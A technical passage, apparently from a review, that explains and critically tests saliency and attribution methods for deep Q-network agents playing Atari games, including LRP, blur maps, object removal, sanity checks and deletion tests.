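Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also deals with flat regions, but it isn't a derivative. It starts with the Q-value itself and divides it among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share among its inputs, until it reaches the pixels. In the basic version, an input receives a share in proportion to its part of the unit's weighted sum:

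R_i = Σ_j (x_i W_ji / z_j) R_j

Here R_j is the relevance of unit j and z_j is its weighted sum, including the bias. At s0, the first hidden unit contributes 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 to Q(left). Its weighted sum of 0.4 consists of 1.0 from x1 and −0.6 from the bias, so x1 receives 1.2 × 1.0 / 0.4 = 3.0 and the bias receives −1.8. By the same rule, x2 receives 3.2 and x3 receives 0. These pixel relevances equal gradient times pixel value. If the rule instead gives nothing to the biases, the pixels receive 1.2, 2.0 and 0, as with integrated gradients from black. Anyone reporting an LRP map therefore needs to state the rule used at each layer.

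Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different results for two networks that compute the same function, so two DQNs with identical Q-values in every possible state might have different LRP maps. The plain gradient avoids this problem because it depends only on the function. LRP is therefore a doubtful tool for comparing agents, although it may still help trace how one network arrives at its output.

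### Pixel changes that no game produces

The gradient points in the direction that raises the Q-value fastest, and this direction usually looks like static. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* argues that gradient maps are hard to interpret for this reason: the changes they describe can lack any physical meaning. The method in that paper blurs one patch of the frame at a time and measures how far the output moves. The altered frame is

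s′ = s ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, A is a blurred copy of the whole frame, and M is a mask that is largest at the centre of the patch and fades to zero around it. The blur has a width (standard deviation) of 3 pixels and the mask one of 5. The paper studies A3C agents, and its score for their value estimate translates directly to a Q-value:

S = ½ (Q(s,a) − Q(s′,a))²

The paper also hypothesizes that its maps are easier to read than gradient maps because they measure change in a meaningful direction. The difference Q(s,a) − Q(s′,a) approximates a directional gradient, which is the rate of change along one chosen direction. Here that direction leads towards a blurred patch, whereas the plain gradient can point anywhere.

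We can test this on the three-pixel network by placing the pixels in a row, with values 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, and altering one at a time. A wide blur replaces a pixel with the average of all three, 0.5. This leaves x1 unchanged, so x1 scores 0 despite having the largest derivative in the network. Lowering x2 from 0.8 to 0.5 reduces Q(left) by 1.2, for a score of 0.72. Raising x3 to 0.5 has no effect. A narrower blur averages each pixel with its immediate neighbours, so x1 becomes 0.65. Q(left) then rises by 0.9 and x1 scores 0.41, while the other two scores stay the same.

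None of these changes crosses an edge, so each difference is exactly the gradient multiplied by the step, and the paper's claim holds in that sense. But the step differs from patch to patch, and the score isn't divided by the step's length. A patch therefore scores highly if the network is sensitive to it and the blur changes it a lot. The middle of a uniformly coloured wall scores zero however much the Q-value depends on it, because blurring doesn't change it. Squaring also hides the direction of the effect, so a viewer can't see that blurring x1 raised Q(left) while blurring x2 lowered it.

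The claim holds less well for small objects, because the blur changes their pixels by a large amount. A single white pixel on a black background, blurred with a width of 3 pixels, keeps only 1/(2π × 3²), or about 2%, of its brightness. The paper describes the blur as adding uncertainty about where the ball is, but it nearly deletes a ball one or two pixels wide. Such a large change probably crosses many edges, so the difference no longer approximates the gradient at the current frame. By completeness, the difference equals the sum of the integrated gradients over the altered pixels, with the blurred frame as the baseline. It therefore has the same weakness as integrated gradients, since the result depends on what the baseline shows.

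Whether the direction is meaningful depends on the game. The paper rejects the older technique of covering a patch with a grey square because the square adds its own edges and colours. That is a good objection for photographs, but in Breakout, painting the ball black gives a frame that the game produces after the player loses a ball and before the next one appears. The game never shows a blurred ball. If blurring the ball changes the Q-value, the cause may be the missing information or the network's arbitrary response to an unfamiliar smudge, and we can't tell which from the score.

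A DQN takes a stack of four frames as input, so the user must also choose which frames to blur. The agents in the paper receive one frame at a time and remember earlier ones, so the method blurs only the current frame. In a frame stack, blurring only the newest frame makes the ball vanish suddenly, while blurring all four also removes its history. The resulting maps measure different effects, so the caption should state which frames were blurred.

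Rosynski and colleagues dispute the original complaint, writing that meaningless directions are not always a problem for gradient methods. But their good results came from guided backpropagation, which isn't a true gradient, and they rated the plain gradient poorly. Their results therefore provide little support for the plain gradient map, which the complaint was about. Saulières relays a more useful suggestion from later work on blur maps, which is to first determine what kind of alteration suits the task.

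### Objects made of many pixels

A network can respond to an object even when changing any single pixel of it has no effect. Suppose a ghost covers two pixels, both with the value 1, and the network's response to it is 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2). Blacking out either pixel leaves the response at 1, because the other is enough, but blacking out both reduces it to 0. The gradient is also zero for both pixels.

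Iyer and colleagues therefore remove the whole object. They paint it in the background colour to form a new state s_o, and define its saliency as

w = Q(s,a) − Q(s_o,a)

For the two-pixel ghost, this gives 1. If each pixel of the three-pixel network is a separate object on a black background, it gives 1.2, 2.0 and 0, the same as integrated gradients from a black image. The two methods match here because each hidden unit takes input from only one pixel. In a real DQN, the units combine many pixels, so the results will generally differ.

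A positive w marks what Iyer and colleagues call a "good" object, since the predicted reward falls without it. In the thesis *Transparency in Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks*, Sundar (2018) develops the same method but subtracts in the opposite order, so dark objects support the action and light ones don't. A reader who applies the wrong convention will mistake objects that lower the predicted reward for objects that raise it.

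As with gradients, explaining a choice requires the action gap instead of a single Q-value. Removing x1 lowers the gap from 0.3 to −0.5 and makes the agent go right, while removing x2 leaves the gap unchanged. Either measure takes little computation. Iyer and colleagues count two forward passes per object, but all objects can share one pass on the unaltered state, so k objects need only k + 1 passes.

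Sundar gives an argument for working with objects that deserves some caution. He or she used the fast gradient sign method to disturb frames from Freeway and Space Invaders:

s* = s + ε sign(∇J)

Here J is a loss that involves the agent's chosen action. In one Freeway frame, the disturbance changed the action from up to down. As ε decreased, the noise remained only on objects, and Sundar concludes that objects matter most to the agent's decisions. However, the formula changes every pixel with a non-zero derivative by ε, so a smaller ε should make the noise fainter everywhere without confining it to objects. Rounding to whole grey levels might explain the pictures, as might a version of the method that scales the noise by the size of the derivative. If the noise was scaled this way, the largest derivatives would already lie on objects, which would support pixel maps as much as it would count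 against them.

Removing an object requires finding it first. Li and colleagues made template images by hand and searched each frame for matches, so their maps can show saliency only for objects that have a template. The score display or a patch of road would be missing even if the agent relied on it. Sundar avoids templates by grouping neighbouring pixels of similar brightness and merging groups of fewer than five pixels. This can find unexpected objects, but it may split one object into several or lose a very small one.

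The hole left by the removed object must also be filled. Filling it with the background colour works well on Breakout's black screen but leaves a visible patch on a patterned one. Sundar instead fills the hole from its edge inwards, with weighted averages of the surrounding pixels. Even a perfect fill can produce an impossible state. Ms. Pacman is always in the maze during play, so a large change in the Q-value when she is removed is weak evidence of how the agent uses her position. Moving her would be a better test. The object must also be removed from every frame in the stack, and from the extra object channels that Li and colleagues add to some of their networks, or the network still receives its position.

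Two objects can be redundant in the same way as the two pixels of the ghost. If two ghosts block the same corridor, removing either one may leave the Q-value unchanged, so both get a saliency of zero. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for image classifiers and for models that answer questions about pictures. Scoring regions one at a time can miss evidence that counts only in combination, so the paper's method searches for the best set of regions of a fixed size. It samples many sets, keeps those with the strongest effect on the output, and samples more sets like them. An Atari frame rarely needs such a search, because ten objects form only 45 pairs and a program can remove each pair in turn.

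A method that only deletes objects will rate x3 in the three-pixel network as irrelevant, because setting it to 0 changes nothing. But placing something bright there lowers Q(left) by 1.0 and makes the agent go the other way. In a game, x3 might be an empty stretch of corridor that matters because no ghost is in it. Finding such places requires adding objects as well as removing them, at positions where the game could actually put them.

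## Testing whether a map reflects what the agent uses

Every method described so far produces a map for any network and any frame, and the map can look sensible even if it has little to do with the agent. A map is faithful if it agrees with what the network's output depends on. Looking at a map can't establish that it is faithful, because someone who knows Breakout expects highlights on the ball and will notice them more readily than the rest. Four tests give better evidence, ranging from a few extra runs of the network to experiments on the game itself.

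### Comparing predicted and actual changes

The gradient predicts how much the Q-value will move when the pixels change, so the cheapest test is to change them and see. If g is the signed gradient at the current frame stack s0, and δ lists the change made to each pixel, the two numbers to compare are

predicted change = Σ g_i δ_i
actual change = Q(s0 + δ, a) − Q(s0, a)

A sensible way to test the map is to change the 20 pixels with the largest derivatives, then 20 random pixels, then the pixels of whichever object the claim is about. In each trial, the change starts at one grey level (1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1) and increases until it matches the change viewers have in mind, such as blacking out the ball. The map passes if the predicted and actual changes in Q-value agree for small pixel changes. It is more useful to know the size at which they stop agreeing, because the map isn't a reliable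 guide to the effect of larger changes. Iyer and colleagues give the linear approximation but don't report how far it holds for their agent.

Tests that use very small pixel changes can fail because of rounding alone. Networks usually compute with 32-bit numbers, which are about 0.000001 apart near a Q-value of 15. If a pixel's derivative is 0.01, changing that pixel by 0.0001 should move the Q-value by only about 0.000001, so rounding may hide the effect. Changing many pixels at once or computing with 64-bit numbers avoids the problem.

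Agreement at one perturbation size doesn't guarantee agreement at the next, because a ReLU may switch on or off in between. The test covers the agent's choice of action only if it is run on the action gap. Any correctly computed derivative will pass, even if the Q-value itself is badly wrong.

### Randomising the weights

A saliency method might produce much the same map for every network, trained or not. To test for this, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed replacing a network's weights with random ones and checking whether the map changes. In their example, the linear function w1x1 + w2x2 has the gradient (w1, w2), so new weights necessarily give a new map. They either randomise all the weights, at once or layer by layer in a cascade, or randomise a single layer and leave the rest intact.

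For a DQN, the maps from the trained and randomised networks should use the same frame stack and action, since the randomised network may have a different greedy action. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists the similarity measures that Adebayo and colleagues used. Spearman rank correlation compares the order of the pixels, the structural similarity index compares local patterns, and the third correlates histograms of gradients, which summarise the edges in a picture. A faithful method should give low similarity between the two maps. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports a rank correlation close to zero for integrated gradients on an image classifier as soon as the last layer was randomised.

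The same paper found that randomising the network's weights changed the maps from every tested method that leaves the gradient unmodified during backpropagation. Guided backpropagation, which modifies the gradient, is the best-known method to fail this test. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) repeated the test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and again found that guided backpropagation produced similar maps before and after randomisation. RectGrad, a stricter variant of guided backpropagation, also failed.

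A plain gradient map of a Q-value will therefore almost certainly pass the randomisation test, so passing is only weak evidence that the map reflects what the agent uses. The test is more informative when applied to the finished picture, with the map overlaid on the game frame. If the overlay looks much the same after randomisation, most of what the viewer sees comes from the frame.

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a second test, which trains a new network on shuffled labels and compares its maps with the original ones. A DQN has no labels to shuffle, so the nearest equivalent would be to train an agent on shuffled rewards. That would require a full training run and may produce an agent that never reaches the later screens of the game.

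Researchers have since disputed what a failure means. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) accepts that a good map should depend on the weights, but argues that methods can fail the test for other reasons. One reason is that the original tests used maps of absolute values. Suppose randomisation changed the output weights 3 and 4 in the three-pixel network to −3 and −4. The gradient of Q(left) would change from (6, 4, 0) to (−6, −4, 0), but the map of absolute values would stay the same.

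The three-pixel network also illustrates a second reason. Its third ReLU is off at s0, so the derivative for x3 stays at 0 no matter what weights replace those in the output layer. Part of the map stays the same because the lower layer still has its trained weights, so a high similarity score at this stage of the cascade would not mean the method is flawed. The 2022 paper also cites work in which methods passed or failed depending on the task and the model. This matters for games, where a mostly black screen could make two maps look alike.

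Passing a randomisation test can also be misleading. *Investigating sanity checks* suggests that random weights make a network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier. A map may then change because of the added noise, which is little evidence that the original highlights were right. Sarpong and Commey call randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient, which seems right.

Rosynski and colleagues argue that the criticism of guided backpropagation does not apply to game-playing agents. They compared six kinds of gradient-based map by eye on four agent designs, two of them related to the DQN, in Breakout and Seaquest. They saw stronger contrasts between positive and negative values in the guided backpropagation maps of better-trained agents. The maps also helped them find two wiring errors in one agent's value stream, which were not apparent from its score of over 3,000 points in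 Seaquest.

That is decent evidence that guided backpropagation reacts to large faults in a network. It doesn't refute Adebayo and colleagues, because a map can react to such faults even if edges in the frame determine most of its appearance. Rosynski and colleagues don't list weight randomisation among their experiments, though it would have addressed the dispute directly and taken them minutes.

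### Deleting pixels in order of saliency

A third test removes the pixels that the map ranks highest and measures how far the score falls. If the ranking is good, removing a few pixels should lower the score a lot. Sarpong and Commey credit the current form of this test, and its reverse, insertion, to work by Petsiuk and colleagues on image classifiers. Insertion starts from a blurred or blank image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, which should raise the score quickly if the ranking is good.

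When the test is applied to a DQN, the absolute change in the Q-value is a better measure than a drop in it. Deleting evidence for "dog" should lower a classifier's score for "dog", but deleting a ghost from a game frame may raise a Q-value. One can also count how often the greedy action changes, or let the agent play on the altered frames and record its score.

These measures can rank pixels differently. In the three-pixel network, blacking out x2 lowers Q(left) more than blacking out x1 does, but only blacking out x1 changes the agent's action. The gradient of Q(left) ranks x1 first, so it scores worse on the drop in Q(left) than a map that ranks x2 first. The gradient is correct, but it doesn't predict the effect of a change as large as blacking out a pixel.

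The damage from deleting pixels should also be compared with a baseline. The standard baseline deletes pixels in random order, but random single pixels rarely hit a small ball, so nearly any map will beat it in Breakout. Deleting random patches of the same shape and size as the areas deleted using the map would be a harder baseline, and so would using a map computed from a randomised network.

Helmboldt ran the playing version of this test for his master's thesis in 2022. He trained two agents on Breakout with double DQN, a variant of DQN that reduces the overestimation of Q-values. Both had the same architecture, but only one received a signal during training when it lost a life. That agent averaged 380 points, and the other averaged 38. At every step of play, his program computed a saliency map from the intact frame stack, painted the top-ranked pixels black, and let the agent act on the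 altered frames.

He deleted up to 10% of the pixels and recorded the share of deleted pixels at which an agent's score first fell below 5% of normal. For the stronger agent, whose clipped reward was 100, that threshold is a reward of 5. This corresponds to random play, since 99% of 1,000 random games ended with a reward of 5 or less.

| Method | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.3% | 0.5% |
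| RISE | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| Plain gradient | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| LIME, Quickshift segments | not reached | 1.4% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| LIME, Felzenszwalb segments | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Grad-CAM | not reached | 2.7% |
| SmoothGrad | not reached | not reached |

(LIME divides the frame into segments, hides some of them at random and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. Quickshift and Felzenszwalb are two ways of drawing the segments.)

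The plain gradient did well here. Deleting 1.5% of an 84 by 84 map blacks out about 106 positions, and these included the ball in many frames. With LRP, blacking out only about 35 positions removed the ball completely from the stronger agent's frames. Unlike the basic rule in the previous section, this version of LRP sets the pixel values to 1 in the first layer so that bright pixels don't get more relevance just for being bright.

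The table's figures are rough, because each rests on a single game per deletion level and the scores varied widely. With some maps, the weaker agent scored twice its normal result after deletions. The weaker agent's 0.3% for LRP comes from a downward spike in a curve that swung between 0% and 35% of its normal score. For the plain gradient, the stronger agent first fell below the threshold at 1.5% but stayed below it only from about 4%. The eight deletion orders also don't include a random one for comparison.

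SmoothGrad and the two Grad-CAM methods may also rank low because of how the thesis computes them. According to its pseudocode, they differentiate a loss that compares the network's Q-values with a target, rather than the greedy action's Q-value itself. The target keeps the greedy action's Q-value and sets the others to zero. If the loss is a squared error, the greedy action contributes nothing to the Grad-CAM gradient, because its prediction already equals its target, and it contributes very little to SmoothGrad at low noise. The maps would then mainly describe the other actions. The thesis's version of SmoothGrad also takes absolute values before averaging, which stops the noise from cancelling. So the thesis gives little reason to prefer a plain gradient to a properly computed SmoothGrad map.

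Helmboldt's most surprising finding is that deleting mostly bricks made the agents play almost as badly as if they couldn't see the ball. RISE and LIME produced this result by deleting bricks, often at the upper right, while leaving the ball and paddle visible. He concludes that the agents use these bricks as reference points and recommends using one method of each type, LRP and RISE. He may be right, but the deleted area can change from one step to the next, so the agents may have played badly because they saw bricks vanish and reappear in ways the game never produces. Deleting equally large patches of other bricks would help distinguish the two explanations.

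A deeper weakness of the deletion test is that any player does badly at Breakout without seeing the ball, so a map can score well by marking what the game requires. A ten-line program that finds the ball by its position and colour would probably score higher than every method in the table, although it uses no information about the network. To test what this particular agent uses, deletion must be combined with a check, such as randomisation, that the map depends on the agent.

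### Changing the state of the game

Most claims based on saliency maps concern objects and strategies, but the tests described so far change only pixels or weights. Atrey and colleagues test such claims by changing the game state and letting the game draw the new frame. They first surveyed 90 papers that cited one of four kinds of saliency map, and found 46 claims based on the maps in 11 of them. Forty of the claims (87%) proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, beyond naming what was salient. Only three of the 46 (7%) came with further experimental evidence.

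| Kind of map | Claims | With an explanation | With an experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Perturbation | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Object | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Attention | 9 | 8 | 0 |

According to the full list in the survey's appendix, 17 of the 21 gradient claims in the first row come from the paper by Yang and colleagues, whose masks differentiate attention scores instead of Q-values. The survey is good evidence that, up to 2019, authors rarely tested their claims, but it covers only a few claims about ordinary gradient maps.

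Some claims based on saliency maps are unfalsifiable. Atrey and colleagues cite the claim that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and ask what observation would show this to be false. They recommend that each claim state which objects are salient, what representation this implies the agent has learned, and what behaviour results. One can then predict how changing the objects should affect the representation and the behaviour.

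An intervention used to test a saliency map has to change the game state but keep the concept under study. Atrey and colleagues call such an intervention semantics-preserving. Mirroring the Breakout wall is one example, because the tunnel through it remains a tunnel. They call an intervention fat-handed if it also alters something else that matters. Moving the player, for example, changes its distance to every enemy. Blurring or brightening pixels changes neither the state nor the concept, and they class it as distortion.

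The interventions used ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets a program set the position of every object. The A2C agents played Breakout and Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. Their convolutional layers followed a DQN design, but the agents output a score (logit) for each action and a separate estimate of the state's value instead of Q-values.

#### The mirrored wall

In one Breakout frame, a perturbation map was bright around a tunnel through the bricks. A popular explanation is that agents learn to aim at tunnels, because a ball that gets behind the wall scores many points. If so, the bright area should move when the tunnel moves. Atrey and colleagues tested this by mirroring the wall, first alone and then together with the ball and paddle. The same pattern did not appear around the tunnel's new position in either case. When they shifted the wall sideways, the tunnel became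 less salient towards the left and more salient towards the right.

The paper concludes that location confounded the link between the tunnel and the highlight. This seems right and unsurprising, since only training would make a network with separate weights for each position treat the left and right of the screen alike. The result counts against the claim that the agent aims at tunnels wherever they are, but the agent may still aim at tunnels on the side where it usually digs them. Testing that would require counting where the ball goes after the change, and the paper reports only saliency patterns for this case.

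The mirrored-wall figure also shows only perturbation maps, which are made by blurring patches of the frame. A gradient map of the same agent might have given a different result, because it measures the effect of much smaller changes. Atrey and colleagues say they produced gradient maps in every case study, but they give numbers for them only in Amidar.

#### The displayed score

In Amidar, the score display was often as salient as the player. To find out whether the agent used it, Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways and ran 50 samples of each for 1,000 time steps. All four changed how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early. The saliency of the display, however, followed nearly the same course as in the unaltered game. They then correlated the change in reward with the change in saliency:

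| Change to the displayed score | Object map | Perturbation map | Gradient map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | not given |
| Random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Counting down from 3,000 | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

According to the paper's text, the object-map correlations are insignificant for all but one intervention, but its table shows significant correlations for every intervention except the fixed score. The gradient correlations are all reported as highly significant, but they explain only 7% to 8% of the variation. The authors also seem to have calculated the p-values as if about 1,000 successive time steps were independent. After an early death, they set saliency to zero and held the reward constant, which could create some correlation by itself.

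Atrey and colleagues take this as evidence that saliency doesn't determine behaviour, and the weak correlations support that conclusion. But the experiment also confirms the most modest reading of the maps, which is that the network responds to the regions they mark. The maps marked the score display, and altering it did change how the agent played, though the maps didn't predict how large the effect would be.

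#### Enemies near and far

The third case tested an impression from watching saliency maps of Amidar that enemies seem more salient when they are close to the player. Across 1,000 frames, the correlation between distance and saliency was weak and inconsistent for object maps. For gradient maps it was negative for all five enemies, as the impression suggests, but very weak (between −0.055 and −0.145). Moving enemies towards and away from the player also had no substantial effect on their saliency in any kind of map.

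For gradient maps, their table gives the slope, correlation and p-value of this last experiment as exactly 0 for every enemy. A p-value of 0 would mean overwhelming evidence of an effect, which can't accompany a correlation of 0. Perhaps the calculation failed because the saliency values were constant. Whatever the cause, these entries aren't evidence that distance has no influence on gradient maps.

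Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring hypotheses but not for explaining behaviour. Their method is easy to apply to DQNs, but their results for gradient maps carry over less well because the results come from one game and from agents without Q-values. They define a gradient map as the derivative of the output logits, which have the same shift problem as a classifier's raw scores.

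#### Running the test on a DQN

Someone who repeats such an experiment with a DQN should let the altered game run for a few frames before recording anything, so that all four frames in the stack show the change. Otherwise an object that was moved will seem to have jumped. It also helps to make a matching change to something the map leaves dark, and to start from many states. The claim passes the test if the first change alters the agent's behaviour as predicted and the matching change has much less effect.

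If an agent ignores a moved object, it may never have used the object, or it may use the object only in positions it met during training. The test also checks one claim at a time, so confirming a claim about ghosts in Ms. Pacman doesn't confirm that the agent uses anything else highlighted on the same map.

### A claim about memorised play

Rosynski and colleagues make a claim that should be tested with this kind of experiment. Their dueling DQN collected a high reward in Seaquest by staying within a certain range of depths and shooting left or right at whatever appeared. In a guided backpropagation map of the advantage stream, one fish stood out while two others had hardly any highlights. They infer that the agent had memorised its behaviour and would hardly react if a fish swam diagonally across the screen.

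The prediction is specific enough to test, but the paper doesn't report testing it. The paper bases its inference on both the map and the agent's behaviour. Much of the evidence comes from the behaviour, since anyone can see where the submarine stays without a map. Faint highlights on distant fish may only mean that those fish made no difference at that moment. The plain gradient maps of the same agent are noisy and add little support for the claim.

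*Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks* tested a similar suspicion by changing the game, and it supplied two of the three tested claims in the survey by Atrey and colleagues. Its visualisations suggested that a Ms. Pacman agent had memorised positions, so the researchers added a pellet right next to a path the agent had followed in training, and the agent passed it by. In Space Invaders, they inverted a triangular formation of enemy ships, and the agent kept shooting from the left as before and failed to clear them. Two examples don't establish how common this is, but either test could have contradicted the suspicion.

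### Whether people can use the maps

People can find a faithful map useless or a misleading one easy to read. Iyer and colleagues ran an experiment on this with 40 participants, using object saliency maps from a double DQN. The agent played Ms. Pacman with extra input channels that marked the objects.

In the first task, participants watched a five-second clip twice and judged whether three frames of saliency maps came from it. In half of the 20 trials, the maps came from another clip, in which Ms. Pacman was in the same area but moved differently. Participants were right in 61.0% of trials (guessing would give 50%), improving from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second. The paper also reports an area under the ROC curve of 0.81 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but this pools the answers of all 40 participants, so it measures the group's combined vote rather than individual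 accuracy.

In the second task, participants predicted the agent's next move. Half of them saw three object maps after the clip, and the other half saw three ordinary screenshots. The map group was right 58.0% of the time and the screenshot group 56.5%, which is not a significant difference. With 20 people in each group, the data are compatible with the maps doing anything from lowering accuracy by about 6 percentage points to raising it by about 9, so the experiment couldn't have detected a modest benefit.

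The averages combine ten scenes with very different results. In one scene, three quarters of the screenshot group expected Ms. Pacman to go left for a cherry, while 60% of the map group correctly predicted that she would continue down towards the pellets. The map group did significantly better in two scenes and the screenshot group in one. None of these three differences would remain significant after a standard correction for ten comparisons.

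Iyer and colleagues write that pixel-level representations "are not intelligible to people" and that object maps are more transparent, but they base this on their own visual inspection of an example. Their experiment did not test this because no participant saw a pixel saliency map, though a third group with pixel maps would have been easy to add. They may well be right, given how speckled gradient maps often are.

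### A console with a known mechanism

Nobody knows independently what a trained DQN uses, so all these tests have to work around that gap. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) presents a system in which the correct answer is known. Maier and colleagues rebuilt the Atari 2600 console itself as two programs through which one can compute gradients. Both exactly reproduce the memory and screen of a reference emulator on 64 games.

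A console works in discrete steps, so its ordinary derivatives are mostly zero or undefined. The programs therefore compute each step exactly in the forward pass and use a smooth substitute in the backward pass. For example, a jump in the game's code either happens or doesn't, but the backward pass treats it as a gradual switch. The resulting surrogate gradients are chosen to be informative and are not true derivatives of the console.

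The main demonstration uses Space Invaders, where pushing the joystick right moves the player's cannon to the right. The direct gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick is zero everywhere, because the cannon's column is a whole number and a tiny push doesn't change it. A map based on this gradient would show the joystick having no effect. When Maier and colleagues let the cannon's position vary smoothly between columns, all of the gradient for "right" fell on the cannon, and the reverse calculation gave +35.7 for right, −35.7 for left and 0 for up and down. Because the console's wiring is known, they can tell that the second result is correct and the first is wrong.

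This is a clear example of a real dependence with a zero gradient, like x3 in the three-pixel network. Maier and colleagues use gradients to explain the console, and they say that they neither rank attribution methods nor study a learned agent, so this isn't a test of saliency maps for DQNs.

Connecting a DQN to such a console could still make maps easier to check. By the chain rule, multiplying the derivatives of a Q-value with respect to the pixels by the derivatives of the pixels with respect to the console's memory would estimate how the Q-value changes when an enemy moves slightly, rather than when its pixels get brighter. One could then move the enemy in the game and compare the actual change in the Q-value with the estimate. The network itself would be no easier to interpret, because knowing how the console draws a ghost doesn't reveal what the agent has learned about ghosts.

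## Comparing agents by adding up saliency over objects and training

A claim such as "DQN agents rely on the bricks more than other agents do" covers many frames and several trained networks, so a single map can't support it. The usual approach is to reduce each map to one number per object and average those numbers. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) did this for DQNs in Breakout. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues) extended the approach to four learning algorithms.

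### From maps to object totals

The first step is to fix a set of frame stacks. Lapuschkin and colleagues let a fully trained network play 2,000 frames, took 500 from the early game and 500 from the late game, and ran 200 saved snapshots of each network on them. Because the frames are the same, any difference between two maps comes from the networks. If each snapshot had generated its own frames, those from early snapshots would probably never have shown a tunnel through the bricks. However, a weak agent would rarely reach some of these frames itself, so training has done little to determine its Q-values there. Beylier and colleagues got similar results with fixed and newly generated frames.

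The next step is to label the pixels of each object and add up the absolute derivatives. If P_o(s) is the set of pixels that belong to object o in stack s, the object's total over N stacks is

T(o) = (1/N) Σ_s Σ_p |∂Q(s,a)/∂s_p|, with p running over P_o(s)

A moving object needs its own label in each of the four frames. Otherwise the derivatives at the ball's earlier positions count as background.

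Dividing each object's total by the sum over all labelled objects gives its share. Over several frames, the result depends on whether the totals are added before dividing or the shares are averaged afterwards. Suppose the bricks and the ball have totals of 1 and 9 in one frame, and 90 and 10 in another. Adding first gives the bricks 91 out of 110, or 83%, while averaging the two frames' shares gives them 50%. Adding first gives more weight to frames in which the Q-value is more sensitive to the pixels. *Global Saliency* (2019), which measures how much image classifiers depend on artefacts in their data, recommends normalising within the image or across the data set for any method that lacks completeness, as the plain gradient does. The same paper also offers an alternative that ignores scale and counts how many of the most salient pixels fall inside the region.

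The last step is to repeat the analysis for several agents trained with different random seeds, and for snapshots from different stages of training. Ten agents and 50 frames give 500 maps, but only ten independent results about the algorithm. The snapshots should include the untrained network, because a pattern that looks sensible isn't necessarily the result of training. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) reports that the saliency maps of untrained networks already correlate positively with where people look.

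### How an object's area affects its total

The following numbers are invented. They describe one 84 by 84 frame of a game like Breakout.

| Region | Pixels | Average size of derivative | Total | Share of the three objects | Average relative to the whole frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 4 | 1.80 | 7.2 | 24% | 139 |
| Paddle | 24 | 0.20 | 4.8 | 16% | 15 |
| Bricks | 900 | 0.02 | 18.0 | 60% | 1.5 |
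| Background | 6,128 | 0.01 | 61.3 | not counted | 0.8 |

The bricks account for 60% of the objects' saliency even though a typical brick pixel has a derivative 90 times smaller than a ball pixel's. Dividing by area ranks the ball above the bricks. The last column uses Lapuschkin and colleagues' measure, the average saliency over the object's pixels divided by the average over the frame.

Methods for photographs also divide by area. *XRAI* (2019) builds a saliency map from image segments by adding the segments that gain the most attribution per unit of area. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) divides the attention on each object by the object's area to test whether a vision model favours small objects.

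An object's total saliency gives the largest change in the Q-value, under the linear approximation, when each of the object's pixels gets brighter or darker by the same small amount. For a step of 0.01, that change is 0.18 for the bricks and 0.07 for the ball. The average saliency gives the effect of changing one typical pixel.

When all the bricks become slightly brighter together, the change in the Q-value depends on the signed sum of the derivatives, which neither number gives. If all 900 brick derivatives are positive, the signed sum is 18, and a step of 0.01 raises the Q-value by 0.18. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel. The signed sum is then typically about 0.02 × √900 = 0.6 in size, and the same step changes the Q-value by only about 0.006. The bricks' total saliency is the same in both cases, so it makes sense to report the signed sum as well.

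Dividing by area also has a weakness, because the result depends on where the label ends. Lapuschkin and colleagues put a two-pixel margin around the ball. In the invented frame, this would enlarge the label of a 2 by 2 ball to 36 pixels and cut its average from 1.80 to about 0.21, almost the same as the paddle's. A margin can still make sense for gradients, which often peak next to the ball.

Object size can distort a comparison between agents even on the same frames, where the bricks are equally large for everyone, because some agents' maps are noisier than others. The bricks cover 900 of the 928 object pixels, so they would get 97% of the objects' saliency if every pixel had the same derivative. A noisier map therefore has a brick share closer to 97%, even if the agent's network uses the bricks no more than another agent's does.

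### Brick shares in Breakout

Beylier and colleagues trained ten agents with each of four algorithms: DQN, QR-DQN (a variant of DQN that predicts a distribution of returns), A2C and PPO. A2C and PPO learn action probabilities directly, along with an estimate of the state's value. All the agents had the same three convolutional layers and a last hidden layer of 512 units, but their output layers differed.

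The main results use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides an output among the pixels and isn't a gradient. The calculation first divides the output among the 512 hidden units and keeps those that account for 90% of it. It then makes a pixel map for each of these units and adds up the relevance on each object, without dividing by area. These sums are weighted by the unit's own relevance and averaged over 50 frames. The shares for Breakout cover the ball, paddle, bricks and score display, but not the background.

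Early in training, the share of saliency on the bricks and the displayed score fell for all four algorithms, while the share on the ball and paddle rose. This happened before the agents' scores had improved noticeably. The bricks' high starting share may simply reflect their size. Later, their share rose again to about 60% in DQN and QR-DQN agents but stayed at about 20% in A2C and PPO agents.

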